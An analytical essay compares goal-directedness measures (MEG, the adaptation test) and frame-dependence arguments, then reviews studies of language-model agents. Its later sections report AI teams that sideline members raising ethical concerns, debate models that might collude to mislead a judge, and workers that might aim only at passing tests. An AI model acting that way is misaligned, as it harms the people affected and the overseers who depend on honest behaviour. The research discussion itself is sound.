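MEG doesn't require solving such equations when an analyst scores one mouse, because the other mouse's behaviour is part of the data. Rajcic and Søgaard worry about a mouse that sees its rival move away from the cheese and has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Suppose the second mouse can't smell anything and moves after the first. If the first goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the second does best by following it. If the first is bluffing and goes the wrong way 80% of the time, the second does best by going the opposite way. In both cases, a second mouse that always makes the better choice scores 0.69, and the analyst needs the first mouse's record to calculate this, but no theory of what each mouse thinks the other is thinking.

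The cooperative version, in which both mice benefit whoever finds the cheese, works like the valve example. If both always go to the cheese, neither makes a difference alone, so each scores 0, while the pair scores at least 0.69. Each mouse's utility depends on the other's decision, because either can find the cheese for both, although Rajcic and Søgaard describe this as a case in which it doesn't.

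MEG has a more serious problem with competing agents than the one raised in the MEG paper. When the owner wanted to keep the cheese from the mouse, the only equilibrium was for both to choose at random. Random choice scores 0 for every goal, so MEG finds no goals in two perfectly rational opponents, whether it measures them separately or together. The adaptation test would still identify both as agents, as long as the model gives each its own outcome, because either would change its behavior to exploit an opponent who became predictable.

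Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the computation needed to find equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is an obstacle for anyone who has only a model of many interacting agents and wants to predict their response to a change. An experimenter with the actual mice can make the change and wait for their behavior to settle.

Group scores can be hard to compute. The algorithms of MacDermott and colleagues rely on each attainable utility having exactly one most random policy. The two valves have more than one when water is certain, since either valve can be the one left to a coin toss. The calculation for two valves is short enough to do by hand, but nobody could check every lopsided arrangement that way for hundreds of agents that each see something different, and the published algorithms don't apply.

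### The verdicts side by side

The MEG scores in the table are for behaviour in the original environment, in nats.

| System | MEG | Adaptation test | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and milk seller | 0.69 each, 1.39 together | Two agents | MEG adds up evidence across unrelated goals |
| Fair coin and clerk | Coin 0, clerk 0.69, both 0.69 | The clerk only | The coin wouldn't respond to a different clerk |
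| Willing colleague and clerk | Colleague 0, clerk 0.69, both 0.69 | One agent, two decisions | The colleague would respond to a different clerk |
| Two controlled valves | 0 each, 0.89 together | One agent, two decisions | Each valve matters only when the other is shut |
| Two rusted valves | 0 each, 0.89 together | No agent | Neither valve can respond |
| Partners stuck on the worse option | 0.69 each, 0.31 together | One agent | The adaptation test changes one policy at a time |
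| Actor with a perfect critic | 0.69 for the estimate, 0.69 for the reward | The actor pursues the estimate | The two goals come apart only if the world changes and the critic doesn't |
| Rock that fits the pipe | 1.10 | No agent | The rock wouldn't change with the pipe |
| Frozen bandit policy | 0.69 | No agent | The policy wouldn't change with the payouts |
| Mouse and owner choosing at random | 0 each, 0 together | Two agents | Each would exploit a predictable opponent |

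## Is the boundary found in the system or chosen by the modeller?

Both tests require someone to choose the variables first, and a different choice can change the verdict. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning four commitments that an observer makes beforehand. They call the choice of these commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that the verdict depends on it. Abel's co-author Jonathan Richens also worked on the adaptation test.

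### Four commitments

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as something that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to meet them. Abel and colleagues start from this definition and argue that an observer can't establish any of these properties without first settling something else.

An observer who calls a system separate has to draw a boundary around it, and can often reasonably draw it in several places. Abel's group borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world. An engineer can likewise count a whole neural network as part of a learning program, or count only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as environment. The best policy can differ between these two choices because the program receives different inputs in each.

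The adaptation test can label the tip of a stick as a decision or a chance variable, depending on what the modeller includes. If the graph includes the hand, the tip and the object it touches, the hand's movement is the decision and the tip is a chance variable. If the modeller leaves out the hand, the tip becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues note that the children of a missing decision take over its label. The two graphs are consistent because they predict the same movements of the tip. Choosing a boundary here comes close to choosing which system to ask about. Abel's group accept that the boundary property may differ from the others for that reason, and say their case doesn't rest on it alone.

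Their next property is being the source of one's own actions. A bird flapping its wings has this property, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. They claim, citing Kenton's group, that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another refutes its presence. Kenton's example of the thermometer and its blueprint doesn't show this, because all three versions of the graph contain an agent and only the labels move. The agent does vanish if a modeller drops both the position and the cheese from the mouse's graph. But Kenton's conditions for finding a decision require the model to include the utility or a variable on the path to it, so this smaller graph doesn't refute the agent's presence.

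The example of the language model that reads about an altered heater is better evidence for the claim. The verdict depended on whether the modeller included the user's message in the graph, and neither choice is an obvious mistake.

The modeller also has to commit to which goals are of interest, because any system with outputs can be described as pursuing something. Abel's group imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which could be described as its goal. Suppose it has three settings, 18, 20 and 22. Its MEG score for keeping the room at 20 is the maximum, log 3 or 1.10 nats. If the occupants ask for each temperature equally often, its score for matching their requests is zero. So MEG doesn't exclude the silly goal of always keeping the room at 20.

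On adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Kenton's group make that decision with their two checks for a terminal edge. One can reject that standard, but it isn't arbitrary, since they chose it to separate things that act for reasons from things that merely vary.

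Abel's group then conclude that agency depends on the frame because each of its required properties does. This step needs another premise. Suppose a system counted as goal-directed only in frames where it didn't count as adaptive. It wouldn't be an agent in any frame, so the verdict would never change. Showing that the verdict depends on the frame requires a system that has every required property in one frame and lacks at least one in another. The language model may be such a system, but the general claim about agency remains unproved. The group describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

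The word "arbitrary" has even less support. The paper shows that several commitments are possible, but people can have good reasons for choosing one of them. Abel's group say that defending principles for choosing a frame is an open problem, and they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. If that principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

### A fit between two things

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion from Dennett's intentional stance. On that account, a reason is the best explanation somebody can give for an action, and several explanations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and so can't be objective.

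Analysts choose the hypothesis, but how well it fits can still be objective. Two analysts who agree on the variables, the options and the supposed goal will both give the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time a score of 0.19 nats, because the mouse's behaviour then determines the score.

MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. That implies a system can be goal-directed even if nobody has picked the variables that would show it. Goal-directedness in this sense is hard to define without a modeller. Taking a system's highest score over every possible set of targets doesn't work, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum when the targets are its own actions. Taking the lowest score doesn't work either, because every system scores zero for something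 it can't affect. Somebody has to restrict the targets, and the restriction needs a justification from outside the measure.

Looking inside the system may not avoid the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights achieve the same goal.

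The experiment doesn't show that the weights leave the goal undetermined. A linear network computes a single linear function, which anyone can work out by multiplying its layers together. If the two tasks require different functions, this calculation tells the networks apart, so the weights contain the information in a form that these classifiers failed to learn. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may explain the result.

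The practical disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. They would accept measures of goal-directedness as one tool among others, if researchers state the modelling assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. They prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want.

### One mouse, two drawings

The adaptation test requires the modeller to divide variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, which MEG doesn't. In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues draw the mouse that can see the cheese in two ways. The first drawing has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether it gets the cheese. The second adds a mechanism for each. The adaptation test finds an agent only in the second drawing, while MEG gives the mouse the same score in both. They call the two drawings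 essentially the same causal model, and complain that Kenton's paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The criticism is partly of their own work, since MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers.

The objection has two parts. The first is that the test misses an agent when the diagram leaves out the mechanisms. That is true, but the smaller diagram also contains less information. A live mouse and a clockwork mouse that made the same moves would have identical three-variable diagrams, although only the live mouse would change its behaviour if the cheese started making it ill. The smaller diagram therefore can't show whether there is an agent in the adaptation test's sense.

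The other objection is that "mechanism" is just a label. But if someone erased the labels from the six variables of the icy box and kept all seven arrows, we could restore them. The definition requires as many mechanisms as object-level variables, so three of the six must be mechanisms. It also forbids arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, so every cause of a mechanism must itself be a mechanism. The iciness, the cheese distribution and the policy form the only set of three variables that contains all its own causes.

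Other graphs are ambiguous. Suppose a town's climate affects both how the sky looks in the morning and the residents' policy for carrying umbrellas, and the sky and the policy determine who carries an umbrella today. The definition permits two ways of dividing these four variables into mechanisms and events. The mechanisms could be the climate and the policy, or they could be the climate and the morning sky, which would make the policy an event. Anyone who knows the town would choose the first division, but the arrows alone give no reason to.

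Kenton and colleagues offer repetition as a way to settle such cases. Over repeated days, the sky changes while the climate and the policy stay the same. Everitt relied on the same idea when answering Ryan Carey.

This answer works where runs can be repeated and everybody agrees how long a run lasts. If a run is a mouse's whole stay in the box rather than a single day, the policy it ends up with is an outcome of the run, and the mechanism behind that outcome is how the mouse learns. The test is then whether anything would change how mice learn if learning had different effects, and a positive answer may bring evolution inside the boundary. Each run length gives a definite answer, but to a different question. If a company merges with its rival only once, the modeller has no runs to repeat and must divide mechanisms from outcomes by imagining repetitions.

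### Mechanisms in the modeller's head

Roman Leventov goes further, arguing that if a modeller can't intervene on a mechanism and observes it only through the variable it governs, the mechanism is the modeller's invention and could be anything. In his view, what physically exists is somebody's belief about the mechanism, formed by watching events, so the arrow should run from the event to the belief. In the mouse example, he would place all three mechanisms in the mouse's brain, with arrows from its experience of the ice and the cheese.

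This seems wrong for the icy box. Sand on the floor changes how often the mouse slips, whether or not the mouse notices it. The floor's iciness can therefore differ from the mouse's belief about it, and a modeller who needs both should include both in the model. The adaptation test assumes that the mouse finds out about the change, which links its belief to the floor, but the two remain distinct.

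Leventov also cites the recommender whose designers give it a model of the user. Kenton's group draw this user model as an object-level variable, but Leventov considers it clearly a mechanism for the user's original opinions. However, the user model is a record of those opinions, and deleting it wouldn't change what the user thinks, so it doesn't produce them.

The criticism has more force where no experiment is available. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be fully clear how to measure and intervene on every variable, including every mechanism. Leventov agrees with the advice but thinks it conflicts with much of the rest of the paper. The conflict is smaller if the advice requires only that each intervention be well defined, not that anyone can carry it out. Nobody can move the Moon, but it is clear what it means to say that the tides would be weaker if it were farther away. It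 isn't clear what it would mean to change how a nation's character produces its foreign policy while leaving everything else alone. A modeller who included a mechanism like that could get any boundary they liked.

Leventov also objects to Kenton's rule against variables whose values logically exclude one another, because a reasoner with limited resources may sometimes do better with a model that breaks it. Because of this rule, the test merged the mouse with the owner who loses the cheese. A modeller who broke it would keep both outcome variables and might find two agents. In this case the boundary depends on a convention about good modelling, since the mouse and the owner behave the same way whether or not the modeller follows it.

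### What the modeller can't choose

Once the variables are clear enough to change and measure, the modeller no longer decides whether the system contains an agent. Suppose a stream carries rocks of many sizes into a pipe until one gets stuck. A wider pipe would catch a bigger rock, so the size of the stuck rock responds to the width of the pipe. An analyst determined to find an agent might point to this response, but it fails the second check for a terminal edge, which the plumber's choice of rock passed. If somebody fits a bypass so that the same amount of water flows whether or not a rock blocks the pipe, a wider pipe still catches a bigger rock, so the response doesn't depend on what the rock does to the flow.

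Causal abstraction also limits which groups can count as one agent. When five shops had no effect on each other's profits, all 52 ways of grouping them were valid. Suppose instead that two of the shops compete, so that a common owner would set different prices from two separate owners. Assume that a group's goal must be the sum of its members' profits. The 15 groupings that put those two shops together then make false predictions, which leaves 37 valid ones. If every group of two or more would behave differently under a common owner, only the model with five agents is valid. The modeller therefore chooses from a set of valid models that is determined by how the shops behave.

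These limits are only as strict as the rules for building models, and Jørgensen and colleagues openly leave the choice of utility and much of the mapping between interventions to the modeller.

Dennett's defence of patterns gives another reason to think the boundary is found in the system. He argues that regularities like the one his Martians miss in the stockbroker's movements, which he later called "real patterns", exist whether or not anybody looks at the level where they show up.

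A group can have such a pattern when its members do not. Suppose two people each control a valve, and every hour exactly one valve is open, apparently at random. Somebody who studied either valve alone would see what looked like coin tosses, however long the record. Over ten hours, two independent valves could produce 1,048,576 different joint records, but this pair can produce only 1,024. That regularity exists whether or not the modeller chooses to look at both valves together.

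However, the pattern doesn't show where an agent stops, because a metal rod that shut one valve whenever the other opened would produce the same records. Dennett's argument makes it reasonable to believe that there are facts about a group that can't be seen in its members. But finding out whether such a fact is about a goal still requires interfering with the valves, or at least comparing the goal with a simpler explanation such as the rod.

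### Relative, but to what?

Some researchers think that any dependence on a frame gives too much away. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so that agency could no longer be an objective feature. They also distrust behaviour as a guide, because quite different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. They propose looking at how a system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

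- **Class I** systems turn inputs into outputs without memory.
- **Class II** systems have internal states, so past inputs matter, but their rules for transforming inputs stay fixed.
- **Class III** systems change those rules as a result of their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents on this account, though being in Class III isn't enough to make something an agent.

Kagan and colleagues define the classes by equations that relate a system's input to its output, so someone must first decide where the system begins and ends. They acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy, especially for systems nested inside larger ones. Their examples show how much the choice of boundary matters. They put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although both switch a heater fully on or off.

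Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on below 18 degrees and off above 20, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The system stores whether it was heating if the heater is part of it, but the thermostat needs no memory if the heater is outside and its state is one of the inputs. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how the modeller describes the system. One can describe the bandit algorithm as a policy that changes after each reward (Class III) or as a fixed program that stores past rewards and uses them (Class II). Abel's group used this ambiguity to argue that adaptation depends on the frame.

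The objection also wrongly assumes that what is relative can't be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and at 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

Physicists can convert speeds between reference frames and know which quantities stay the same, but Abel and colleagues give no conversion rule for agency and don't identify what stays the same. Causal abstraction comes closest to a conversion rule. For the actor-critic system, it specifies how to get from the two-agent graph to the one-agent graph, and it guarantees that both predict the same actions, states and rewards under matched changes. The number of agents therefore depends on the frame even though these predictions don't.

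A verdict such as "this system contains two agents" is incomplete until the analyst specifies the variables, the permitted changes and the standard of adaptation or prediction, just as a speed is incomplete without a reference frame. Once the analyst has specified them, the verdict can be plainly wrong. The analyst's purpose can often justify these choices too. For example, concern about tampering with the critic justifies using the detailed graph.

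The choice is still partly arbitrary when two frames serve the same purpose equally well. For the baker and the milk seller, the one-agent and two-agent models give the same total profit whenever the profits are changed in a way both models can represent. An analyst who cares only about that total can call the shopkeepers one agent or two, and no experiment that makes only such changes and measures only the total will show that either description is wrong.

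## What boundary have studies of language-model agents assumed?

A deployed language-model agent usually combines a trained model with a prompt, tools and a memory of earlier steps, and sometimes with other copies of the model. An analyst could draw the agent boundary around any combination of these parts. Miehling and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its tools. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a single model with a role assigned by a prompt. By this second definition, a project manager and two programmers running on the same model are three agents.

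Researchers on AI welfare face a similar choice of boundary. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes proposals that identify an AI individual with one running instance of a model or with a persona. It also reports a finding by Douglas and colleagues that how a prompt frames a model's identity can influence its behaviour. Describing a boundary in a language model's prompt might therefore change how the model behaves, whereas a modeller's choice of boundary doesn't affect how a mouse behaves.

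### A model and its instructions

In their 2025 study of language models, Everitt and colleagues treated one model with a short system prompt as the agent. They scored how fully it used its abilities, with the ratio described earlier for the mouse with a poor nose.

To estimate those abilities, they tested each model on the parts of a task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

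With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower averaging 15 cm, and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit its towers to an average of 16.8 cm, but they actually average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task and 3, 4 or 5 blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Measuring each block once would put a 9.5 cm block and a 10 cm block in the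 wrong order about 36% of the time, compared with 14% when averaging nine measurements of each.

The study split the task into subtasks, but the same model did all of them, so the agent itself was not divided. One check came close to moving the agent's boundary. To test whether long conversations were causing the poor results, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves. An analyst who counted the program that gave them the subtasks as part of the agent would therefore often find the agent more goal-directed than the model alone.

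It is just as hard to say whether the prompt belongs to the agent or to the environment. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. If the prompt is part of the agent, the two prompts produce two agents, one more goal-directed than the other, but if it is part of the environment, a single agent adjusts its effort to the prompt. The scores also measure goal-directedness only toward the goal stated in the prompt. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

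### Looking inside the model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems, some with a training signal from every token and others with a signal from only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. They used the sparse signal to imitate infrequent rewards, which they associate with planning ahead. A classifier trained on one set of problems could tell the versions apart on another set, with some noise. Xu and Rivera treated just the fine-tuned weights as the agent, and it took no actions in any environment. The classifier detected how they had trained a model, which is weak evidence about whether the model has a goal.

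Arghal and colleagues studied both behaviour and activations. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B with a prompt. It was given a text map of the whole grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and chose one move at a time. In their comparison of moves with decoded maps, every move was optimal on grids without internal walls, but only 67% of moves were optimal on the most maze-like grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The useless key mentioned earlier was in a version without the door, where the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

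A model can make a bad move because it has a mistaken picture of the grid or because it pursues the goal weakly. To separate these causes, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to work out what was in each square from the model's activations. The network was correct about 75% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the maps decoded before reasoning. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one. The researchers attribute many of the model's failures to its inaccurate picture of the grid.

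There are reasons to doubt this. Averaged over the same grid sizes, 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explained the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. Two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so even an unrelated map would justify some of the mistakes by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest their method forced a blurred location into a single square. The match improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but this also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

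Decoding a map from activations doesn't show that the model uses the map. The researchers swapped in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they swapped every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Swapping a single layer at the kind of token they had used for decoding had no effect. An analyst therefore can't yet treat the decoded map as a variable inside the agent that affects its choices.

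Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding most of the grid, so that the agent needed a memory. They gave the model a record of its earlier positions and moves, but it still retraced its steps and walked into walls. Adding its earlier reasoning to the record didn't help. They left this version for future work, although it would have been a natural way to compare a model with and without one of its parts.

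### One model or a team

Shen and colleagues came closer to varying the boundary by giving the same jobs to a single model and to a team of its copies. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers scored each solution on business results and ethics. The ethics score measured how well proposals followed principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, while for software it depended on how much misinformation the recommender picked or how many sepsis cases the system missed. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers also gave the single model a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate the team's discussion.

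The table gives the team's score minus the single model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams got better business results than single models but behaved less ethically in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two settings but not in the third. Single models refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap.

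The transcripts suggest how a team can behave differently from its members. Agents with narrow jobs ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped emailing those colleagues. A team could therefore deliver a proposal that some of its members had refused to work on.

This experiment compares two systems, though, rather than two boundaries around the same system. It also doesn't establish what a team is pursuing. In the news task, Shen and colleagues gave false articles more views on average. If they swapped the view counts and had a new team do the task, a team pursuing views would choose accurate articles, but a team that favoured sensational headlines would not.

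Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, compared the parts of a group with the whole. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent raised its guess by 5, the total would rise by 50, so the group did best when its members reacted differently.

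One of the measures is the information that the group's current error gives about its next error, minus the information that each agent's guess gives separately. A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas plus advice to think about what the others might do. The measure was above its chance level under all three. However, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence comes from combining many groups. A second measure, how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, was clearly positive only with the third prompt. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts.

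Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective. But integration in this sense doesn't require a goal. The metal rod that shuts one valve whenever another opens would also make the pair more predictable than its parts. Riedl notes that this kind of structure appears in simple systems, including models of contagion.

### A test for a coordinator and its workers

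Neither experiment tested whether the parts and the whole of one system pursue the same goal. Jørgensen and colleagues propose using causal abstraction to ask when language models with separate prompts and objectives act like one agent. The models could coordinate through messages, shared memory or changes to their environment. One application is debate, where two models argue against each other so that a human can judge which is right. If both came to pursue some goal other than truthful argument, the debate might no longer protect the judge from being misled.

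Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining their method with the measures of individual goal-directedness by Everitt's and Xu's groups, but their only experiment simulated voters. They would count a model as rational if its policy came within a set margin of the best one. That margin needs to be narrow, because any behaviour would count as rational under a wide enough one. Their method describes policies that have reached equilibrium, so it would not cover agents still adjusting to each other.

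Suppose a coordinating model builds the news recommender with three workers. It writes a ticket for each: one ranks the articles, one filters them and one tests the code. The ranking worker might care about views or only about passing the tests in its ticket. A test of the whole system and its parts would need at least these interventions:

- Swap the view counts of true and false articles, tell all four models, and let them respond. If the recommendations switch, the system as a whole adapts.
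- Repeat the swap, but replace the coordinator with a script that sends its old tickets. If the ranking still switches, the ranking worker responds to views and not only to its ticket.
- Tell the models that the site will now show articles at random whatever the ranking. A worker that ranks articles to get views should stop responding to the swap.
- Announce that the site will use the code whether or not it passes the tests. A worker that still tries to pass cares about passing for its own sake.
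- Replace one worker with a script that does its job badly. If the others make up for it, they are responding to more than their own tickets.

Suppose the recommendations switch when the coordinator can write new tickets but not when the old tickets stay in place. The detailed graph might then contain a coordinator that pursues views and workers that pursue passing the tests. A one-agent model with views as its goal could still be valid if it predicted the right recommendations for every set of view counts, but, as with the critic, it would not cover tampering with one worker.

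The result also depends on how the coordinator gives its instructions. A ticket is an event in a single run, so the coordinator can still affect views while an experimenter holds the workers' policies fixed. If the coordinator instead writes the workers' permanent prompts, and the modeller counts those prompts as part of the workers' policies, holding the policies fixed removes its influence. The adaptation test would then miss the coordinator, as it missed the teacher who set exams.

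If all four models are copies that share weights, retraining changes all four policies at once, so the experimenter can't tell which copy caused a change in the result. Replacing one copy at a time with a script or a different model avoids this problem.

Each of the four models can be left free or replaced by a script, which gives 16 arrangements. Testing each arrangement with both sets of view counts, and with the site either using or ignoring the ranking, brings the total to 64. At 50 runs each, the number Shen and colleagues used for their software tasks, the experiment would take 3,200 runs. Arghal and colleagues planned 3,000 for their main grid comparison, although a run with four models writing software would take far more computation than a walk across a grid.
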